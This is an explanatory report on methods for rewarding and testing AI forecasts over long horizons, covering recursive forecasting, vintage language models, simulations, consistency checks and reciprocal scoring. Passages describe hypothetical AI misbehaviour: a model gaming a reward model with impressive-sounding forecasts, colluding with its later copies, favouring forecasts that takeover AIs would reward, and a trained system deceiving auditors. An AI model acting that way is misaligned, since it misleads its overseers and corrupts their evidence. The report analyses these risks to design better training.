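Skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones, so developers might prefer to reward long forecasts directly, but the outcomes are years away. A judge could rate each long forecast as soon as the model makes it, but could only assess how convincing the forecast looks. Recursive forecasting is a proposed alternative in which the model predicts its own next forecast, so developers can grade each forecast in a chain soon after the model makes it.

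### Long forecasts that only look good

*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, illustrates the problem with an invented model called Requiem. In August 2032, Requiem's forecasts for the next week or two are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best superforecasters. Its user then asks about the presidential election in November. Requiem's reasoning is more polished than in its short forecasts, but over the following weeks events don't go as that reasoning suggested, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have been able to answer.

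In the story, developers graded forecasts against outcomes only if they resolved within about a month. They graded longer forecasts immediately, using the score from a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately over short periods, but to make its longer forecasts sound impressive.

This case is hypothetical, and the forecasting projects described earlier didn't test it, because they trained models on outcomes and left out questions that would resolve late.

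Requiem could have forecast the election well, so its problem is also different from a failure of transfer. It is a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Poor long-range forecasts could come from either problem. A better clue would be a long-range forecast that relies on intermediate events the same model considers unlikely when asked about them separately.

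### A chain of short forecasts

Arun's remedy is to replace the three-month election forecast with three one-month forecasts. The table adds invented answers about one candidate's chance of winning and uses squared error as the loss.

| Date | Question to the model | Answer | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your 7 October forecast? | 55% | 62%, the September answer | 0.005 |
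| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October? | 62% | 58%, the October answer | 0.002 |
| 7 October | Will the candidate win? | 58% | 100%, because the candidate wins | 0.176 |

Each answer earns its reward a month later, and only the October answer needs the election result. The August answer is still a forecast of the election, as we can see by working backward. In October, the model does best by reporting the candidate's true chance of winning, given what it knows. If in September it expects that chance to be either 70% or 40% in October, with equal probability, its expected loss from reporting p is

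(p − 0.55)² + 0.0225

The best report is 55%, the average of the two, which is also the candidate's chance of winning given what the model knows in September. The same reasoning applies to August, and the best reports are the same under the log score.

The condition behind this is that today's forecast should equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁]

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Forecasts can still change a lot when news arrives, but the forecaster can't predict the direction. If a forecaster at 55% expects to be at 60% tomorrow on average, its forecast should already be 60%.

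Language models often break this condition. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' beliefs at the start and end of their reasoning, using a separate model to estimate both from the text. A rational forecaster's starting belief should not predict the change. The paper used the slope of a regression line to measure how far the models' starting beliefs did predict it. A slope of 0.1 would mean that if one question's probability starts 50 points higher than another's, it also rises 5 points more on average.

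The slopes were positive across many models and prompts, so the models tended to become more convinced of their initial beliefs. Forecasting was among the subjects most prone to this, and steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. These tests covered single sessions of reasoning, while a recursive chain has to satisfy the condition over months of news. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced a similar drift through fine-tuning, but only across repeated answers to one question with no new evidence.

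A forecaster can satisfy the condition without being accurate. A model that answers 50% every month is perfectly consistent until the outcome arrives, so the method depends on grading the last forecast against the outcome itself.

### Temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, a family of methods that trains each prediction on the one that follows it. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traces the approach to a checkers program from 1959 and gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The standard update is

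V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the prediction in the current situation and V(s′) the prediction in the next one. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, r is any reward received in between, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Forecasting has no rewards in between and no reason to discount, so r is 0 and γ is 1. At the last step, the outcome replaces V(s′).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. With a learning rate of 0.1, learning from Tuesday's forecast raises the prediction for days like Monday to 52.5%. Learning from the outcome means waiting until Saturday, then moving the prediction to 55% if it rains or 45% if it doesn't. If Tuesday's 75% was right, the probability-weighted average of those two results is also 52.5%, so learning from the next forecast gives the same average correction sooner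 and without the randomness of a single outcome.

Sutton's other example is a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to the bad one, but the player happens to win. A player who learned from the outcome would rate the new position as winning, while one who used temporal difference learning would correctly rate it as bad.

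Temporal difference learning is meant to improve a model's predictions, while Arun's method is mainly meant to give a capable model a reason to use its ability. Arun hopes it will work fairly well even before any training. Both methods differ from AlphaBet's training at several dates, which scored every forecast against the event's final outcome.

Temporal difference learning is especially promising for rare events. If a disaster requires three stages, each with a 10% chance of following the one before, its overall chance is 0.1%. If we watched 1,000 cases from start to finish, we would expect to see one disaster, and our estimate of the overall chance would typically be off by about 100% of its true value. If we instead watched 100 cases at each stage for a single step, about ten per stage would advance. Multiplying the three observed rates would give an estimate that is typically off by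 about 54%, from 300 short observations.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for systems with a finite number of states. In the cases they study, learning from complete records can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of states, while the amount needed for temporal difference learning grows only polynomially. The records used for temporal difference learning can also be much shorter than the typical wait for the event.

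The proof requires observed transitions from every state, including the late stages, and state descriptions that contain everything relevant to what happens next. Researchers can meet these conditions for some physical systems. But nobody has observed the last stages before an AI-caused catastrophe, so a model has no transitions from those stages to learn from.

### Experiments with later forecasts and market prices

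Arun proposes recursive forecasting but doesn't test it. The closest experiment found used a small neural network instead of a language model. In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Frost, Li and Harris (2024) trained the network on records of about 65,000 patients at a Boston hospital. One version learned to match its own prediction made about a day later, and at the end of the stay its target was whether the patient survived. Other versions learned directly from whether patients died within a fixed period. They tested the versions on other Boston patients and on patients in Salzburg, Austria.

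The table shows discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher forecast than one who survived.

| Hospital and deaths to predict | Trained on later forecasts | Trained on 1-day deaths | Trained on 28-day deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, within 1 day | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.833 |
| Boston, within 28 days | 0.839 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Salzburg, within 1 day | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.783 |
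| Salzburg, within 28 days | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.688 |

Learning from later forecasts worked better than learning from outcomes on the long horizon, and its advantage was larger at the unfamiliar hospital. Learning from later forecasts did worse on the one-day horizon, where outcomes arrive quickly anyway. Frost and colleagues suggest that outcome-trained models fit the chance events in individual patients' histories too closely.

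The result is also evidence that training on short horizons transfers to longer ones, because the version trained on one-day deaths ranked patients by their 28-day risk about as well as the version trained on 28-day deaths. Its probabilities would still be too low for the longer period, since more patients die in 28 days than in one, which discrimination doesn't measure because it depends only on the ranking. Four weeks is also short compared with a decade, and patients in intensive care follow much more regular patterns than politics or technology. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* applies a similar idea to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event.

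The closest evidence for language models comes from training them on market prices, which are traders' forecasts. Levy's main experiment gave models a short news summary for each of Polymarket's 512 most-traded questions and rewarded them for matching the current price. The scores below are average log scores, calculated with the market's probabilities in place of outcomes. Values closer to zero are better.

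| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |

The larger trained models were not measurably better than the smaller ones, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did. The models also relied on bad summaries. When one summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel-Iran ceasefire had resolved yes, a trained model gave a probability of 100% while the market stood at 0.6%.

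These models were trained to match the price at the time of the forecast, not to predict how it would change. Training them to predict the price a month later would have been closer to recursive forecasting.

Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but they can reflect thin trading or traders copying one another. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using prices alongside outcomes and describes an earlier method that combined the two. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, that method counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct.

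### How a small bias grows

Grading a forecast by a later one also passes on any bias in the later forecast. Arun considers a model that seeks reward but also leans toward optimism, so that it maximizes its expected reward plus a bias term. If the bias term is 0.04p and the model expects its next forecast to be m, then under the Brier score it chooses p to maximize

−(p − m)² + 0.04p

The slope of this expression is −2(p − m) + 0.04, which is zero at p = m + 0.02. The model therefore reports 2 points more than its expected next forecast. If that expectation includes the same lean, the model adds those 2 points to a number that is already too high. With a true chance of 50% and twelve monthly links, the last forecast is 52%, the one before it 54% and the first 74%. A single forecast graded against the outcome a year later would be 52%.

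The lean barely affects the links' own scores, worsening each by 0.0004, or about 0.005 over all twelve. But when scored against the election result, a forecast of 74% has an expected Brier score 0.058 worse than the correct forecast of 50%.

Arun states that the bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. For the log score, the same calculation gives

p = m + 0.04p(1 − p)

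Each link then multiplies the odds by about 1.04, so the odds grow exponentially. But p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, so a link adds at most 1 percentage point to p, half as much as under the Brier score.

| Links | True chance 50%, Brier | True chance 50%, log | True chance 1%, Brier | True chance 1%, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 62% | 56% | 13% | 1.3% |
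| 12 | 74% | 62% | 25% | 1.6% |

The difference is largest for rare events, where the Brier-graded chain turns a 1% risk into a 25% forecast. The comparison assumes the same bias term under both scores, though a given bias could be stronger relative to one score than to the other.

Arun replies that training penalizes the bias at every link, because a forecast of 74% scores worse if the next forecast averages 72%. This should work well for the earlier links. If forecasts typically move by 5 points a month, a 2-point gap reaches twice its standard error after about 25 independent chains. The last link is harder to correct. When an event has a 50% chance, its outcome is always 50 points away from that chance, so detecting the same gap takes about 2,500 outcomes. Training could therefore remove most of the accumulated bias fairly quickly but leave the 2 points from the last link. Developers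 who used the method only to elicit forecasts, without training, would not get this correction.

A consistent bias in one direction is a realistic concern. When Guo and colleagues tested existing models on stock returns before training their own, the models predicted gains in 69–76% of cases, but only 51% of the returns were positive.

Markets can have the same problem. A commenter on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed chained questions about next year's forecast to give people better incentives on questions about 2050. Traders in an ordinary market already have a similar incentive to predict next year's price, since they can sell long before a question resolves. But a trader who expects others to overpay next year also has a reason to overpay now.

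### What the last link requires

With recursive forecasting, a model predicting an event in 2036 could receive a reward every month from 2026, but its developers would not learn whether the forecasts were right until 2036. Without that final result, the model could earn rewards for any prediction as long as its forecasts agreed. Longer gaps between forecasts would leave fewer steps at which bias could accumulate, but each reward would take longer to arrive.

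Learning from other questions can help before the 2036 question resolves. By 2035 that question will have a one-year horizon, and the model may have already learned from many other one-year questions. Temporal difference learning uses experience from other cases in this way, as with the familiar losing position in Sutton's game. That experience helps only if the situation in 2035 resembles the earlier ones.

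The measured outcome also has to be trustworthy. In the earlier example of a resolver that misses some events, a 60% chance of the event became a 44% chance of a yes resolution, and every forecast in a chain would be trained toward 44%. Arun gives the example of asking which technique for detecting misaligned AI will work best, when developers can measure success only on flawed models they built themselves. Training would then reward the forecasting model for naming the technique that does best on those flawed models, even if that technique misses real misalignment.

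If the model expects AIs that take over to control its later rewards, it also has an incentive to give the takeover forecasts those AIs would reward. Arun therefore suggests using the method mainly for questions that will resolve well before any takeover, or asking about earlier warning signs, such as failures of the measures meant to keep AI under control.

The model must also believe that developers will grade it the way they said they would. If it suspects a test with no later grading, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Arun suggests that grading only some of the time might work almost as well. That is true for a model that cares only about the score, since a one-in-ten chance of grading shrinks all the expected losses equally. But the optimistic model above would lean by 20 points per link instead of 2, because its bias term would stay the same size while the expected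 penalty shrank.

Finally, the model has to choose each forecast to maximize that forecast's reward alone, because a model that maximizes the total reward across the chain can do better by reacting slowly to news. Suppose its first forecast is 50%, and it then learns that the event is certain to happen. Moving straight to 100% gives losses of 0.25 and 0, while moving to 75% gives two losses of 0.0625, which add up to half as much. Arun designed the method for models that seek reward only over a short period, and it could encourage hedging in models that plan further ahead. Arun also mentions that a model might collude with its later copies to make rewards easier to earn, but is unsure how serious this risk is.

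### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it describes. In another of Arun's hypothetical cases, several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for new models. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that it can't risk slowing down alone, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

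A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this and can make it worse. For example, the companies might have an 80% chance of staying cautious if the published forecast is above 50%, and a 5% chance if it is below. Forecasts of 80% and 5% would both be calibrated, since each would produce the chance it states. But the expected Brier score is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, because the outcome is more certain in the second case. A model that minimizes its expected score would publish 5% and help cause the race.

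This can happen with any method of rewarding forecasts, but a recursive chain produces a new forecast at every link, and each one is another chance to influence events. The risk grows if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Developers could keep the forecasts private, but private forecasts can still affect the decisions of whoever reads them. Developers could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but once people have seen it, there is no outcome to grade it against.

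Arun also warns against using recursive forecasts as the reward for training another AI system. If developers rewarded a system according to a forecast of whether later audits would find it misaligned, the system could learn to deceive the auditors instead of becoming safer.

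## Training and testing on history, simulations and consistency

Recursive forecasting needs a real outcome at the end of every chain, so it can't quickly show whether a model's ten-year forecasts are any good. Researchers have proposed four other ways to avoid the long wait: questioning a model whose knowledge stops decades ago, asking a model about a simulated world, looking for contradictions among a model's forecasts, and comparing its forecasts with those of other forecasters.

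### Models whose knowledge stops in the past

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. A model whose text ends in 1913 can forecast the decade to 1923, and researchers can grade the forecasts immediately. Owain Evans proposed testing forecasting methods this way in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Researchers can't test ordinary models this way because, as Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu explain, when a model answers questions about a period its training text covers, nobody can tell whether it is forecasting or remembering.

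Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 and describe it in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model with a 1930 cutoff. A team of economic historians built a third model, Ranke-4B, in several versions with different cutoffs. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The last column gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

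| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books | 43% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Not reported |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, patents and other sources | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | About 36 trillion tokens | 77% |

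### Surprise at later events

So far, the makers of talkie and TypewriterLM have mainly measured how surprising their models find descriptions of later events. If a model gives a text of n bytes (about n characters) the probability P, its surprise is

surprise = −log₂(P) / n

in bits per byte. Each extra bit halves the probability. If surprise at a 100-character description rises by 0.1 bits per byte, the model considers that text about 1,000 times less likely.

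Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Its surprisal, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Vintage models had higher surprisal for events after their training cutoffs, while the surprisal of the modern Llama-3.1-8B changed little over time.

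These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they don't measure forecasting ability. A model can assign a description a low probability because of its wording, however likely it would rate the event. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from before 1919 and found that, in matching sentences, the largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on later vocabulary than on period vocabulary. Luo and colleagues' measure also includes the phrase giving the year, and a model that has rarely seen "1969" in training will assign it a low probability regardless of the event.

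A fairer test would compare two descriptions in similar words, one true and one false. If the true one is 2 bits less surprising in total, the model assigns it four times the probability, which is an 80% forecast if those are the only two possibilities. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores models in roughly this way, but on how well they represent the years 1831 to 1930, not on what came later. The basic version of talkie had the best Brier score, 0.157, ahead of a modern model more than five times its size at 0.161. When models had to write their own answers, vintage models could not compete with commercial ones. Training talkie to chat cut its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions from 44% to 25%. A vintage model's probabilities may therefore be more useful than its written reasoning, which is a problem for methods such as GRPO that train the reasoning.

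Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the talkie announcement doesn't give researchers enough evidence to reproduce its forecasting experiment. The announcement calls the experiment an early attempt and says later tests will measure how accuracy declines as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Researchers have run real forecasting tests with recent cutoffs, but on numbers instead of events. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) trained a separate version of a time-series model for each year and used these versions to predict financial returns. For predictions twelve months ahead across international markets, versions trained only on earlier data had an average squared error 11–13% lower than always predicting the historical average. They also typically did better than versions trained on data from after the forecast date. Later data therefore doesn't always help a model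 predict numbers, but it poses a different problem for language models because later text can contain the answer.

Even without leaked answers, a vintage model can beat chance by relying on general expectations about dates and eras. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models whose training text ended too early to contain the answers still reached a discrimination of up to 0.64 this way, where guessing gives 0.5. A forecasting test should therefore compare a vintage model with a baseline that uses only such expectations, just as a Brier score needs comparing with the base rate.

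### Too little text, and some of it too new

Old text is scarce and full of scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap in knowledge.

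They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but even GPT-4, a stronger model, trailed the human crowd in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 tests. A poor ten-year forecast from a vintage model could therefore mean either that the decade was unpredictable or that the model was weak.

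Text from after the cutoff also gets into the training data through wrong dates in library catalogs or modern introductions and footnotes in old books. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model with a Brier score of 0.20 would score 0.18 if its training data included the answers to a tenth of the questions, an improvement nearly as large as the one Turtel and colleagues got from training in 2025.

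Kocur's audit shows how hard it is to remove such text. Kocur checked documents against the Internet Archive's records and found 13 scans from the Archive's collections of modern books, none of which could be caught by their recorded dates. Searching for modern words produces false alarms. For example, "Stalin" was already a surname in the Polish press in 1914. Kocur estimated that, after the filtering, later text from transcribed literary works, including 1930s translations of Proust, still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection. At the lower rate, a collection as large as talkie's would contain about 100 million tokens of later text.

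Teaching a vintage model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed answers to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of common function words.

Finally, a model may write as if from a period earlier than its cutoff date. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* shows that an old-fashioned prompt can make talkie write like a Victorian, and a more modern one like a writer of the 1920s. Researchers who want a forecast from 1930 therefore have to check that the model isn't answering as if it were 1860.

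### One history, chosen with hindsight

Forecasts can be tested against only one history. The world war that began in 1914 affected almost everything that someone might ask a model with a 1913 cutoff about the next ten years. If the outcomes of 500 questions about that decade have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent outcomes. Ranke-4B uses several cutoffs, which helps, but there are only eleven non-overlapping decades between 1913 and 2025.

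The choice of cutoff can depend on hindsight. Luo and colleagues chose 1913 because it was the last year before the First World War, so any test on the following decade covers an exceptional period. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because older works are out of copyright in the United States, a reason unrelated to later events.

Question writers also know what happened. Suppose people in 1913 could imagine 1,000 developments by 1923, of which 200 occurred. A modern writer might think of 90% of those that occurred but only 10% of the others, which gives 180 questions that resolve yes and 80 that resolve no. The base rate would be 69% instead of 20%, and a model that gave every development a high probability would appear to forecast well.

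One remedy is to take questions from documents of the time. While looking for misdated texts, Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments scheduled until 1968 and a 1911 canal law with estimates starting in 1923. People at the time could have asked, without knowing the answer, whether the borrower would finish paying or whether the state would build the canal. Another remedy is to apply the same question template to every country or published statistic, so that nobody picks the interesting cases.

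More recent cutoffs would solve several of these problems. Luo and colleagues mention existing families of models that have a cutoff in each year from 2000 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. Text from those years is plentiful and mostly digital. Researchers could take a model with a 2013 cutoff, train it on questions that resolved within a few months in 2014, and compare its forecasts for 2015 to 2024 before and after training. That would test whether training on short questions improves ten-year forecasts. None of the vintage projects described here has done it. A larger model would be a better subject but expensive. Evans estimates that training a leading model costs over $200 million, and suggests training in date order and splitting off a copy at the cutoff, so that the vintage model and its modern successor share most of the cost.

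### Worlds that researchers can replay

Unlike real history, a simulation can be replayed many times from the same point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Freeciv experiments, for example, researchers might ask whether one player's empire will survive another 100 turns. If it survives in 120 of 200 replays of the same saved game, its chance of survival is about 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Researchers could then tell that a forecast of 80% was clearly wrong, which they could not do from a single real outcome.

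Suppose the player declares war on a neighbor in another 200 replays from the same position. If the empire survives in 90 of them, or 45%, the war lowered its chance of survival by 15 points, give or take about 5.

Replays could also improve training. A developer could reward a forecast for its closeness to the 60% instead of to a single yes or no outcome, which would remove most of the noise that slowed learning in Levy's experiments. A question about turn 300 takes only a little longer to resolve than one about turn 30, so a developer could train a model on short questions and test it on long ones the same day. According to Alexander, the Institute aims only to compare types of question. It had not published results by November 2026.

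Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the gaps in accuracy between types of question could still carry over. Suppose a model's Brier score in the game is 0.10 on ordinary questions and 0.14 on conditional ones. If it scores 0.15 on ordinary real-world questions, researchers might expect about 0.19 on conditional ones. This is reasonable if the gap comes from the model misunderstanding conditional questions, since it would make that mistake anywhere. AI systems' earlier failures on conditional questions did look like a misunderstanding.

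The inference from Freeciv to real forecasting is weaker for long horizons. Freeciv's programmers specified everything that can happen in the game, so a forecaster never has to imagine a technology or an institution that doesn't exist yet. In the real world, such developments are a large part of what makes it difficult to forecast decades ahead. If a model failed on long games, we would have a reason to distrust its forecasts for 2045, but success would be much weaker evidence that we should trust them.

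### Contradictions that reveal an error

Some forecasts must be wrong whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a commercial fusion plant will operate by 2040 and a 30% chance that one will by 2045. A plant that operates by 2040 also counts for 2045, so the second chance can't be lower than the first. At least one of the two forecasts must be off by 5 points or more. Changing both to 35% improves their combined Brier score in every possible case:

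| First commercial plant operates | Forecasts of 40% and 30% | Forecasts of 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Between 2041 and 2045 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Later or never | 0.250 | 0.245 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test with ten kinds of check. A language model takes ordinary forecasting questions and writes logically related ones, and the forecaster answers each separately. To measure a contradiction, they treat the answers as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of a and its opposite a probability of b, the guaranteed profit is

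V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten points, it is about 0.057, because the same gap matters more near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

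They compared a range of forecasters on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024 to see whether the more consistent ones were also more accurate. The table gives the results for six of the checks and for all ten together. A correlation of 1 would mean that more contradictions always went with proportionally worse Brier scores. The last column shows how much the guaranteed profit fell when Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster.

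| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Change after training OpenForecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | −32% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | −50% |
| "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | −78% |
| Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | −23% |
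| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | −13% |
| Chance of A = average of its chances with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 | −64% |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | −44% |

Much of the overall correlation may reflect that better models are better at everything. The same forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. The two conditional checks were clearly better guides to forecasting accuracy than MMLU scores. But all the questions resolved within a few months of one another in 2024, so the study doesn't show that consistency predicts accuracy over many years.

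Chandak and colleagues measured OpenForecaster's improvement in consistency on longer-range questions, which Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028, and gave the model no news. They had not rewarded consistency, so training on short questions was enough to make longer-range forecasts more consistent. The gains were smallest on the two conditional checks, which had tracked accuracy best. On a second measure of contradiction, which fell by 19% overall, one of those checks improved by 3% and the other did not improve. Some of the improvement may come from less extreme forecasts, because training reduced the model's overconfidence and a given gap between forecasts counts for less near 50%.

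Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. The system became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Logic restricts how forecasts relate to one another but barely restricts their level. A model could give a 70% chance of fusion by 2040, 80% by 2045 and 20% for no fusion by 2045, and pass every check even if the true chances were 5%, 10% and 90%. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. So does one that gives every catastrophe a 0% chance and its absence 100%, a habit that short questions might teach. If developers rewarded consistency alone, a model could easily earn the reward in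 these ways.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Some questions resolve too late to reward anyone, and others never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government tried. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If M is the other group's median and a forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is

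(p − E[M])² + Var(M)

The best report is therefore E[M], the median that the forecaster expects. If the other group is well informed and trying to be accurate, and the forecaster can't communicate with it, estimating the truth is one of the best ways to predict its answer. The reward is also less noisy than one based on an outcome. A yes/no event with a 50% chance has a variance of 0.25, while a median that typically moves by 5 percentage points has a variance of 0.0025.

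Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved and found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against outcomes. They also used it to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save. The accuracy result supports using reciprocal scoring to motivate effort. It can't show that the method works for questions about 2050, because forecasts can only be compared with outcomes that are already known.

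The weakness of this method is that it penalizes forecasters for reporting forecasts based on information the others don't have. Suppose a forecaster has found good evidence that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening by 2050, but expects the other group to say 2%. She then expects a penalty of 0.08², or 0.0064, for reporting 10% and no penalty for reporting 2%. If both groups expect too little change, the method rewards them for sharing that error.

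This danger is greater for language models. Levine and colleagues point out that today's models are closely related, because developers trained them all, directly or indirectly, on the web. Two models could agree because they share a mistake. Developers could reduce the danger by letting the other group read each forecaster's evidence before the group answers. If a forecaster's evidence for 10% would move the group from 2% to 8%, the forecaster does best by reporting 8%.

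### Which methods test accuracy over a decade

| Method | What the forecast is compared with | Direct test of ten-year accuracy? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage models | What really happened | Yes, for past decades | Whether the result holds for stronger models and other decades |
| Simulated worlds | What happens in many replays | Only inside the simulation | Developments that nobody programmed |
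| Consistency checks | The model's other forecasts | No | Any error that the forecasts share |
| Reciprocal scoring | Other forecasters' answers | No | Any error that the forecasters share |
| Recursive forecasting | The model's next forecast | Only when the last link resolves | Bias in the last link, until then |

Consistency checks take the fewest resources of these methods, and we can run them on the same model people use and the same questions they ask. But although a failed check proves that something is wrong, almost any probability can pass, so the checks can only lower our confidence in a forecast.

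Vintage models have the opposite limitation. They can be tested against real ten-year outcomes, but a model from 2026 can't be, because its training data already includes those outcomes. The test can still evaluate a training method. If training on short questions improved the ten-year forecasts of models with cutoffs in 2005, 2010 and 2015, developers would have a reason to expect the same from a current model, though they would still be assuming that the next decade resembles those three in the ways that affect whether the training helps.
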